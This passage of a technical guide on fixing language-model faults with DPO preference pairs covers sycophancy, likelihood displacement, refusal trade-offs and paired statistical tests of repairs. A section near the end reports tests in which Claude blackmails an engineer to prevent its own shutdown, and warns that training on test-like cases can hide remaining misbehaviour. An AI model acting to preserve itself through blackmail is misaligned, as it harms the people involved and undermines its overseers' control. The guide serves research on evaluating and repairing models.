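They also looked for the pairs responsible for sycophancy, using the probe method they had used to trace harmful compliance in Olmo 2. Removing up to 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs, out of 260,000, did little to reduce sycophancy. Another experiment suggests that the remaining 200,000 pairs were more than enough to produce the effect. Training on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 14%, 50,000 gave 27%, and 75,000 gave 31%, about as high as the full dataset.

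Reading the pairs would have misled a reasonable reviewer into concluding that the data discouraged sycophancy. When an LLM judge scored the whole dataset for agreement with the user, the chosen responses were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

### Testing the models that write the responses

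A developer therefore has to test the models that write the responses as well as the preference pairs. Before generating any data, the developer can run the two-turn test on each model and compare the average sycophancy rates on the chosen and rejected sides, weighting each model by the number of responses it contributes. Blank and colleagues recommend using models with similar rates, which in practice can mean a large pool of models and a judge. The original preference data for Tülu 3 8B came from such a pool, and DPO lowered that model's rate from 11% to 7%. When the researchers replaced the responses with ones from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27%. Testing the response models for any other fault on the developer's list would also be sensible, although the study measured only sycophancy.

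Matching the writers won't help if the fault comes from an earlier stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage. In all nine comparisons, the model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. On a benchmark where users argue against correct answers, DPO raised Olmo 3 7B's sycophancy rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

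The type of objection probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Users in that benchmark can propose another answer and support it with arguments or citations, while Blank and colleagues' main test used bare objections. When their users named a wrong answer, Olmo 3's rate was 97.5% before DPO and 96.7% after, so DPO had almost no room to raise it.

Yao and colleagues' results also show that the training stage responsible for sycophancy can vary between models. Under a bare objection, the base models they could test mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained version gave in more often than its base model. In Tülu 3, the tendency was strongest after SFT, and DPO then reduced it, while in Olmo 2 it grew at each stage. Developers should therefore test every checkpoint with both kinds of objection.

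## Training on the pairs and combining several repairs

Once the pairs exist, the developer must decide how many to use, how much general preference data to mix in, how long to train, and how far to let the model move from the reference model. Published experiments give rough ranges for these settings, but the best values differ so much between models and datasets that developers still find them mostly by trial and error.

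### Quantity and mixture

The repairs in earlier sections used from a few hundred to 45,000 pairs. Very small sets may achieve nothing. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets with SFT and then DPO. Sets of 65 and 97 pairs raised its score by less than 0.3 points out of 100, and a set of 325 pairs didn't raise it at all. The largest set covered only 65 prompts, each repeated with slightly different rejected responses, so a developer who needs more data should probably look for new prompts first.

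General preference sets are much larger. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes more than 200,000 pairs, and Olmo 3 Instruct's set has about 260,000, of which roughly a tenth have safety prompts. But more pairs don't always help. When Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of pairs from a large and a small model, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the AIME maths test were still rising. They therefore tuned the dataset's size like any other setting, and trained on it only once.

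Mixing general pairs with the targeted ones should help protect the model's other behaviour, but there is no established ratio. Ettinger and colleagues tested mixtures of 50,000 general pairs and 50,000 from a single domain, and found that adding coding prompts lowered the coding scores. How much a model learns about a subject evidently depends on how the two responses in each pair differ, as well as on the share of prompts about that subject. The researchers then designed nine mixtures by hand and kept the one that tested best. A developer repairing a single fault can run a smaller search, keeping the number of targeted pairs fixed and varying the amount of general data.

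### Learning rate and β

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and β affects how far the model can move from its reference model. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen 3 models on Dolci with many combinations of the two. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they estimate that the best combination would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons by an LLM judge. The worst combinations left the model worse than its SFT starting point.

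Choosing the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs worked badly. On a scale where 0 is the best setting tested and 1 the worst, the settings chosen this way averaged 0.62 on chat benchmarks, and the one chosen for the smallest model was the worst of all. Copying settings from another model or dataset was also unreliable. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst one for the 4-billion-parameter model. For the two largest models, the best setting for Dolci was the worst of nine for another preference dataset.

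Short trial runs were more useful. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the settings already had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on the model. Mahadik and colleagues ran each setting only once and used general preference data, so their best values may not suit a repair. With only about a thousand targeted pairs, a full run is short enough to repeat at several settings, and the developer can compare the fault rates directly.

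Values of β are hard to compare between papers. Mahadik and colleagues got their best overall results on Dolci at 0.01, the lowest value they tried, while Geng and colleagues tried 5 and 10. The form of the loss probably explains much of the gap. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response makes a margin on 150-token responses 150 times smaller, so β has to be about 150 times larger to have the same effect.

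A low β also lets each pair influence training for longer. With β at 0.01, a pair's gradient weight falls below 0.05 only at a margin of nearly 300, compared with about 30 when β is 0.1. Even a high β restrains the model less than it might seem. RLHF penalises drift throughout training, whereas DPO's equivalent constraint holds only at the exact solution, as Raheja and Pochhi explain, and a real run stops before reaching it. Nothing in the loss directly limits how the model changes on prompts outside the preference set, so a modest learning rate and early stopping matter too.

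### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable. The table compares the earlier worked example with a run where this happens, using β = 0.1.

| Quantity | At the start | Earlier example | Both responses fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −120 | −118 | −123 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −100 | −104 | −110 |
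| Margin | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.403 |

In the last column, the chosen response is about 20 times less probable than at the start, yet the loss is the lowest of the three. The loss depends only on how the chosen response's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's, and the rejected one's has fallen further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

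The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, others must become more likely. Any exact paragraph has almost no probability to lose, but training usually shifts the probabilities of similar responses in the same direction. The effect is harmless if the gains go to paraphrases of the chosen response, but they can also go to responses that mean the opposite.

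Razin and colleagues showed this with single words. They trained small models to say whether they agreed with a statement, using one prompt and one pair at a time. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more likely were mostly variants such as lowercase "yes".

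A simplified example shows how training on a pair can raise the score of "Yes" even when the pair doesn't contain it. A model scores each possible next word by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that word. Suppose these vectors have a single dimension, negativity, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction of the difference, 2 − 3 = −1. A step of −1 changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +2. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1, but "Yes" is the only word whose score rises.

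*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews a different outcome, a "squeezing effect" in which DPO shifts probability from nearly all responses to the one that was already most likely. This could be unhelpful for a repair, because the most likely response may repeat the same fault in other words.

### A refusal repair that backfired

Razin and colleagues also tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself and used a judge model to label each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals, and used a reward model to choose between responses with the same label. After DPO on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

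Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Making one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, much as with "No" and "Never", and compliance became more likely. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with two non-refusals.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES:

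CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the model's internal states (its last-layer activations) over the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means that training is more likely to lower the chosen response's probability. The formula has the same form as the calculation for "No" and "Never", where 2 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 2. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training.

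They tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset. The higher a group's CHES score, the more probability its chosen responses lost. The number of character edits between the two responses did not predict this drop.

For the refusal data, they adjusted the score for length, because pairs with a long rejected response otherwise tend to score high. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rate fell again when they kept more. Keeping only pairs in which just one response has the fault, as recommended earlier, would already have removed most of the harmful pairs here.

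Another remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen response more probable:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺|

With α at 1 and a response of 150 tokens, the SFT term pushes the chosen log-probability up with a strength of 1/150, or 0.0067. With β at 0.1, DPO's push starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.005 once the margin reaches 30. The SFT term therefore matters most late in training, when DPO has nearly stopped learning from the pair. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

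In *GroupDPO* (2026), adding an SFT term raised an Olmo 3 7B model's average on six maths tests from 42.8 to 46.3 with β set to 2. Keeping the term but raising β to 15 lowered the average to 37.7. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that maths may be especially sensitive to displacement because few responses to a problem are correct. It also reports that several groups attribute displacement to pairs of similar responses but measure similarity differently.

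Changing the loss in other ways can also help. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, three DPO-based methods reached nearly the same final margin, but the chosen responses ended up more probable with the study's new method than with ordinary DPO. A developer should therefore plot the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately, because the margin alone can't show which one changed.

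### Are minimal edits too similar?

Displacement seems to conflict with the earlier advice to build pairs by editing one response as little as possible. If H⁺ and H⁻ are nearly equal, CHES is close to zero, the maximum for two sums of the same size. By that measure, lightly edited pairs are risky. Edit distance failed to predict displacement, but that is only weak reassurance, since a general preference dataset probably contains few pairs that similar.

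D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results fit this concern, since their lightly revised pairs helped far more with APO-zero, which separately raises the chosen response's likelihood, than with DPO. But a small edit also concentrates the training signal on the fault, because tokens before the first change have the same log-probability in both responses and cancel out of the margin.

Ettinger and colleagues concluded that a strong contrast between chosen and rejected responses was essential to Olmo 3's preference data. Their average score rose from 56.3 to 57.4 when they used the worst available response as the rejected one, instead of any response worse than the chosen one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that contrast helps mainly because it comes with better chosen responses. That can't easily explain Olmo 3's gain,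 since only the rejected responses changed, but a one-point difference is modest evidence for either view.

Both studies aimed to improve general quality, for which any kind of contrast may be useful. In a targeted pair, the responses should differ greatly on the fault and little on everything else. Replacing an invented dose with an admission of doubt does this in a few words. Making a refusal slightly politer changes just as many words but carries the risk that Razin and colleagues found. Minimal edits are still the best way to avoid unintended differences, but the developer should check that only the rejected response has the fault, and add an SFT term if the chosen responses start to lose probability.

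### Repairs that affect each other

A model usually needs several repairs, and training for one can undo or exaggerate another. Repairs to abstention and safety refusals, for example, risk interfering with each other because both involve declining to answer.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal inside six models. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt in each set asked for something the model couldn't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asked for something it shouldn't provide. The other two were similar prompts, one for each, that the model should answer. For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the answerable prompts from those for the refused ones to get a direction. At the layer where the two directions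 matched best, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals for lack of knowledge, with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, not far above chance. The two kinds separated most clearly in the last layers, where the model's activations favoured words about uncertainty for knowledge refusals and words about law and privacy for safety refusals.

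Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested the effects of changing these directions and also included questions too ambiguous to answer. Qwen 3 4B had expressed uncertainty when asked about a fictional film character, but after they subtracted the safety direction from its activations, it answered by inventing an actress. Shifting the direction for ambiguous questions affected abstention on unknown facts but not safety refusals. Itai and colleagues warn that attempts to reduce excessive abstention could weaken safety in the same way.

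It is unclear how much the directions overlap. At the layers where shifting them had the most effect, Itai and colleagues measured similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19, far below the other study's figures. The two studies used different models, prompts and layers. Neither team trained a model on abstention pairs and then measured its safety refusals, so the effect of such training is still a prediction. That prediction is plausible enough that a developer who adds abstention pairs should also measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and a developer who corrects over-refusal should check for new hallucinations. Balancing pairs can serve both repairs if they include harmless questions on sensitive topics, with answers the model knows.

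Brevity and caution can conflict more directly, because their preference pairs can contradict each other. Here are invented counts for two repairs, one for padding and one for false statements about medication.

| Repair | Pairs | Caveat only in the chosen response | Caveat only in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 1,000 | 50 | 300 |
| Medication | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Both | 1,400 | 250 | 300 |

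In the combined set, caveats appear slightly more often on the rejected side. If the model treats medication like any other subject, the padding pairs can cancel the effect of the medication pairs. Adding more medication pairs would offset this but could bring back needless caveats on other subjects. A better fix is to add medication pairs in which both responses keep the necessary warning and only the rejected one is padded. The developer should run the earlier check for unintended differences on the combined set as well as on each repair's own pairs.

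The order of training can matter too. Son and colleagues fine-tuned models for both kinds of refusal in sequence. Training for knowledge limits first and safety second preserved general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order substantially reduced both. They did not use preference pairs, so the same order may not be best for DPO. Training all the repairs together avoids having to choose an order, and the data for each repair can limit overcorrection from the others throughout training.

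If a combined run causes a new problem, the developer can leave out one repair at a time to find the source. For three repairs, this takes four runs (one with all three and three with one left out), while testing every combination would take eight.

### Pairs, corrected examples or a grader

The same diagnosis can also supply examples for SFT or a grader for reinforcement learning. If a model ignores the requested order of a list, for example, SFT can use responses that list the items in the right order, and reinforcement learning can use a grader that checks the order.

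| Method | What the diagnosis becomes | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A prompt and a correctly ordered list | Behaviour the model never shows |
| Preference pairs | A correctly ordered list chosen over a wrongly ordered one | Behaviour it shows sometimes, where a contrast makes the fault clear |
| Reinforcement learning | A program or judge that checks the order | Faults that a grader can detect reliably in new responses |

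SFT is the simplest method, and it can introduce an ability that sampling never finds. But imitation stops helping once the model is about as good as its examples. Further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B made Olmo 3's reasoning model worse. Ettinger and colleagues then used Qwen 3 32B's responses as the chosen side of preference pairs, with much weaker responses on the rejected side, and the reasoning model improved.

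Training on preference pairs requires no grader, and the developer can inspect all the data beforehand, but the pairs are fixed. A model trained not to comply after adding a disclaimer might start complying under a fictional framing instead, and if no pair contains that response, nothing in the data discourages it. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that methods like DPO need data covering the responses of any model that training might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best model's responses. One compromise is to sample new responses from the trained model, label them, and repeat DPO, though any bias in the labels can build up with each round.

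In reinforcement learning, a grader scores whatever the model currently writes, so training can catch a fault that changes form. Liu and colleagues note that this takes more resources and can be less stable. The model may also learn to exploit errors in the grader. It has little opportunity to do so when a program checks list order, but more when a judge scores with a rubric (a written list of criteria), particularly for faults such as padding, where judges have their own biases.

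The results for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which went through all three stages, show where each one helped.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

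Reinforcement learning brought the largest gain in maths, where a program can check the answer. DPO improved chat quality the most but lowered the safety score, and some of the chat quality was then lost in the last stage. Each stage used different data and started from the previous stage's model, so these figures don't compare the methods on equal terms. A repair made with pairs can weaken during later reinforcement learning, so the developer may need to add a check for the fault to that stage's grader.

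Laboratory reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe these methods as successive stages. *Jais 2* lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the models that used DPO as a key stage. According to Ettinger and colleagues, developers of open reasoning models had mostly skipped preference training. They found that reinforcement learning helped Olmo 3's reasoning model more after DPO than directly after SFT. OpenAI used SFT and then reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 to produce safe completions.

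## Checking that the repair worked

A repair has worked if the fault is rarer on new prompts, the opposite fault is no more common, and the model's other abilities are intact. A falling training loss is not evidence of any of this, so the developer has to compare the model's responses before and after training. The table lists four tests for a repair of harmful compliance, from narrowest to broadest.

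| Test | Prompts | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| The same fault on held-out prompts | Harmful requests set aside before diagnosis | Fewer harmful answers |
| The same fault in new settings | Harmful requests in other languages, in long conversations or in tasks with tools | Fewer harmful answers here too |
| The opposite fault | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | No more refusals than before |
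| General ability | Maths, coding and ordinary conversation, plus the other faults on the list | Little or no change |

If the first test shows no improvement, there is no need to run the rest.

The new settings should include the model's own, such as whether it reasons before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it about other subjects. With reasoning on, the model behaved no worse than one trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A repair could likewise look complete in one mode but not the other.

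The results for other faults need to be reported separately. In a preliminary run over seven traits, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, but the overall score did not change.

### A paired comparison

Suppose the old model gives harmful help on 120 of 500 held-out requests and the repaired model on 75, so the fault rate falls from 24% to 15%. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt gives more information than comparing their overall rates.

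| | Repaired model answers safely | Repaired model gives harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Old model gave harmful help | 60 | 60 |
| Old model answered safely | 365 | 15 |

Training repaired 60 prompts and broke 15 others. McNemar's test uses only these 75, because the other 425 give no evidence about which model is better. If training had made no difference, a changed prompt would be as likely to get worse as to get better. With b prompts repaired and c newly broken, the statistic, in the form that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives, is

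χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|60 − 15| − 1)² / 75 = 25.8

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 25.8 less than once in a million tests.

The net gain is 45 prompts out of 500, or 9 percentage points. Its standard error is

SE = √( [ (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)² ] / N ) = √( [ 0.15 − 0.0081 ] / 500 ) = 0.017

where N is the number of prompts. The 95% interval therefore runs from 5.7 to 12.3 points. Treating the two sets of responses as unrelated samples would widen it to between 4.1 and 13.9 points.

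Sampling several responses to each prompt can narrow the interval further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, and by 8 points for a paired one. Averaging over many answers per question lowers the paired threshold to 2 to 4 points. Averaging helps so much because, on most of the tests Wang studied, the variation between a model's answers to the same question added more noise than the choice of questions did.

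The same variation means that an unchanged model would appear to repair some prompts and break others. Kaplan therefore recommends a null test, in which the developer samples the old model twice and compares the two sets of samples. The difference should be close to zero.

Testing only on prompts that the old model failed is an easy mistake to make, and a null test would expose it. If the old model fails each of these prompts half the time, sampling it again will seem to repair about half of them. The held-out set should therefore include prompts regardless of whether the old model failed them.

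### When the opposite fault cancels the gain

The developer now tries both models on 250 harmless requests. The old model refuses 5 (2%) and the repaired model refuses 12 (about 5%), because it has stopped refusing 3 and started refusing 10 others. Whether the added refusals outweigh the gain depends on how often each fault occurs and how much harm it does, as in the ranking of faults. Suppose 10,000 conversations include 100 harmful requests and 3,000 harmless ones like those in the test, and that a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a needless refusal.

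| Effect of the repair | Cases per 10,000 conversations | Harm per case | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful answers | 9% of 100 = 9 | 10 | −90 |
| More needless refusals | 2.8% of 3,000 = 84 | 1 | +84 |

The two effects almost cancel, although the first test was a clear success.

The rise in refusals is much less certain than the fall in harmful answers. With so few changed prompts, the exact form of McNemar's test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), the report on a Yiddish language model, explains that this test treats each changed prompt as a coin toss. Thirteen fair tosses split 10 to 3 or more unevenly 9% of the time, so the rise isn't significant at the 5% level. But that doesn't show that over-refusal stayed the same. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 5.6 points, or from 0 to 168 extra refusals in the table, so the repair might cause no extra refusals or do nearly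 twice as much harm as good. Testing 1,000 harmless prompts instead of 250 would make this interval half as wide. Kaplan recommends that anyone who reports "no change" also state how large a change the test could have missed.

### A control and several training runs

The fault rate may fall for reasons other than the targeted pairs, since DPO can change a model in ways unrelated to the fault. To check whether the targeted pairs caused the drop, the developer trains another copy of the old model on the same number of untargeted pairs, with the same settings, and compares the two trained models.

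Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, compared training on targeted and random preference pairs for a model that summarises hospital records. They sampled eight summaries per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a separate verifier model checked each claim against the patient's records. In each targeted pair, the chosen summary had better support than the rejected one and a similar number of claims. The control used the same 1,513 prompts and pool of summaries, but they picked both the pair and the preferred summary at random. They trained each version three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average share of claims that a judge marked as contradicting the records.

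| Training pairs | Judged by the verifier | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Random | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| Targeted | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| Targeted, without controls on claim count and repetition | 1.6% | 8.6% |

Training on random pairs had little effect, so DPO in general can't explain the improvement. The gain over random pairs is about 9 points when measured by the verifier but only about 3 when measured by GPT-4o. The verifier helped build the pairs, so its measurement may overstate the gain. Checking a repair therefore requires a judge that wasn't used to make the data.

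The researchers then froze the model, the prompts and the analysis before testing on 1,000 new patients. By GPT-4o's count, the rate fell from 11.2% to 10.2%, a much smaller drop than on the first test. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval is 0.6 to 1.3 points), and the summaries contained as many claims as before.

A stronger control compares the targeted data with the best general data available. In *Where RL Breaks* (2026), which used continued pretraining instead of preference pairs, data aimed at a model's failures worked better than the same amount of generic data. But for a model that had already been through midtraining, a well-curated maths corpus did as well as the targeted data on school maths problems. When such a corpus already exists, building targeted data may not be worth the effort.

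Training the same model twice on the same data can also give different results, because the random seed affects things like the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This spread was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written. In a separate comparison, 15,607 examples selected for their reasoning structure did no better than the same number chosen at random (69.5% against 69.0%).

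Those runs used SFT, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. The behaviour Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained for was also stable, since the model reasoned in Greek with all three seeds. But a targeted behaviour isn't always more stable than accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score after identical fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

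Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs each version needs:

n ≈ 2 · ( (1.96 + 1.28) · s / d )²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. If fault rates have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, showing a 5-point advantage over the control takes four runs of each version, and showing a 2-point advantage takes 21. McNemar's test can show that one particular trained model is better than the old one, which may be enough to release it, but it can't replace these runs because it doesn't show that the same pairs would work again.

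### EvalRx

*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a five-stage system in which AI agents diagnose a model's failures, propose repairs and test them under fixed rules.

1. Probe: run the model on a fixed set of labelled cases, record each response and its grade, and measure signals that might explain the failures, such as whether rewording a question changes the answer.
2. Explore: test which signals are associated with failure, with a correction for the number of tests.
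3. Diagnose: write one to three hypotheses about the cause, each with a test, an expected direction and a minimum effect.
4. Verify: run those tests without changing them, and mark each hypothesis as supported, refuted or inconclusive.
5. Repair: search for a repair, starting with the least invasive kind, and compare the best candidate with the unchanged model.

The system freezes the cases and the original model's results before any analysis. It assigns each case to an exploration or a confirmation split based on the case's identifier. Diagnosis and the search for repairs use only the exploration split, and the final paired comparison uses only the held-out confirmation split.

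EvalRx accepts a repair if it meets four conditions:

- the diagnosis passed its test;
- the gain on the target behaviour is greater than a minimum, δ;
- the loss on other behaviour is no greater than a limit, ρ;
- the repair is no more invasive than the user allows.

The user sets both numbers in advance. With δ at 5 points and ρ at 2, the refusal repair above would fail because it raises over-refusal by 2.8 points, despite its gain of 9 points. EvalRx measures losses against both the original model and the current version so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. Another round of repair needs new test cases.

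The researchers tested the system on text, image and audio tasks with models from four families. Average accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of family and task type, by 1.4 to 10.9 points. Results on single tasks were less consistent, with improvement in 14 of 16 cases for text, 10 of 12 for images and 6 of 8 for audio. In three case studies, the researchers also reported how many individual cases changed.

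| Task and model | Accuracy | Cases fixed | Cases broken | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts, Gemma 4 E2B | 49.2% → 79.7% | 45 | 6 | Supported |
| Sorting words, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 12.0% → 25.6% | 22 | 5 | Supported |
| Understanding audio, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.0% → 60.2% | 30 | 8 | Not supported |

Each of these results would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests, according to the exact McNemar test. The audio repair worked even though the system refuted one explanation for the failures and could neither confirm nor refute two others. The researchers report this repair separately, as a measured improvement with an unknown cause.

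These three repairs changed the prompt or added steps around the model, such as transcribing a chart before answering. None of them involved training the model, which EvalRx permits only with human approval, so they provide little evidence about how often preference pairs would pass the same rule. The study also didn't compare EvalRx with a direct search for repairs on the same budget, so it is unclear how much the diagnosis contributes.

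### Repairing the test instead of the behaviour

Even results on held-out prompts can be misleading if those prompts closely resemble the training prompts, because a model can learn to behave well in one recognisable kind of situation and remain unchanged elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. In the tests, Claude acts as an agent in a fictional dilemma and has an opportunity to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took the opportunity, averaged over three such tests.

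| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and the reasons for it | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, so these conversations look quite unlike the tests. Training on them still matched the result of the largest set of test-like dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and did better on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour.

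Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak.

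The quality of the reasoning in the responses seems to have mattered a great deal. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

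This study used SFT on conversations, training on documents, and reinforcement learning, all on Anthropic's own models, but not preference pairs. Chosen responses with good reasons would plausibly generalise better in pairs too, provided that chosen and rejected responses are balanced in length. The lesson about testing applies to any training method: at least one test should look unlike the training prompts, and the developer should never build pairs from it.

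### What a failed repair suggests

| Result | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The model almost never gives the chosen kind of response, the pairs don't isolate the fault, or training was too weak | Sample the old model again, reread some pairs, and check whether the margins grew |
| Change only on familiar prompts | The model learned the wording or format of the training prompts | Add different topics, languages and kinds of task |
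| Over-correction | Too few balancing pairs, or too strong a correction, as when a length penalty makes answers too short | Add balancing pairs or weaken the correction |
| A new fault elsewhere | An unintended difference in the pairs, a conflict with another repair, or too much training | Check what predicts the label, leave out one repair at a time, and test earlier checkpoints |

Testing earlier checkpoints takes the least effort of these steps because it needs no new data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined models that began to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Stopping training earlier often avoided the misbehaviour without reducing task performance. When it did reduce performance, the models still made 75% to 87% of the progress on the task.

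Each time a developer revises a repair after seeing the held-out results, the held-out prompts become a little more like training data. After several rounds, the chosen version may have scored well only by luck. The developer should therefore use one set of prompts to choose between versions and keep another for a single final test.

### Letting AI agents run the cycle

AI agents can already carry out the whole cycle of diagnosing failures, making data and training, though not reliably. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, July 2026) tested four agents on six benchmarks. Each agent studied the failures of a Qwen 3.5 base model, built SFT data, sent it to a fixed service that trained and tested the model, and used the results to revise the data. Each agent had up to 16 hours and $500 of training per benchmark.

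| Benchmark | Before training | Weakest agent's model | Best agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |

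The trained model beat the original in 20 of the 24 runs. Beating the original is a fairly easy standard, because a base model can improve just by learning how to work through such tasks. No agent was best on all six benchmarks.

The agents had more trouble learning from their results. In 14 of the 24 runs, a later attempt beat the first. But of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended with a worse attempt and 5 with an equal one. Keeping the best checkpoint limited the damage, but the extra attempts still wasted time and money. Progress could also be sudden. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 scored no more than 15% in its first eight valid attempts, then 55% in the ninth after changing strategy.

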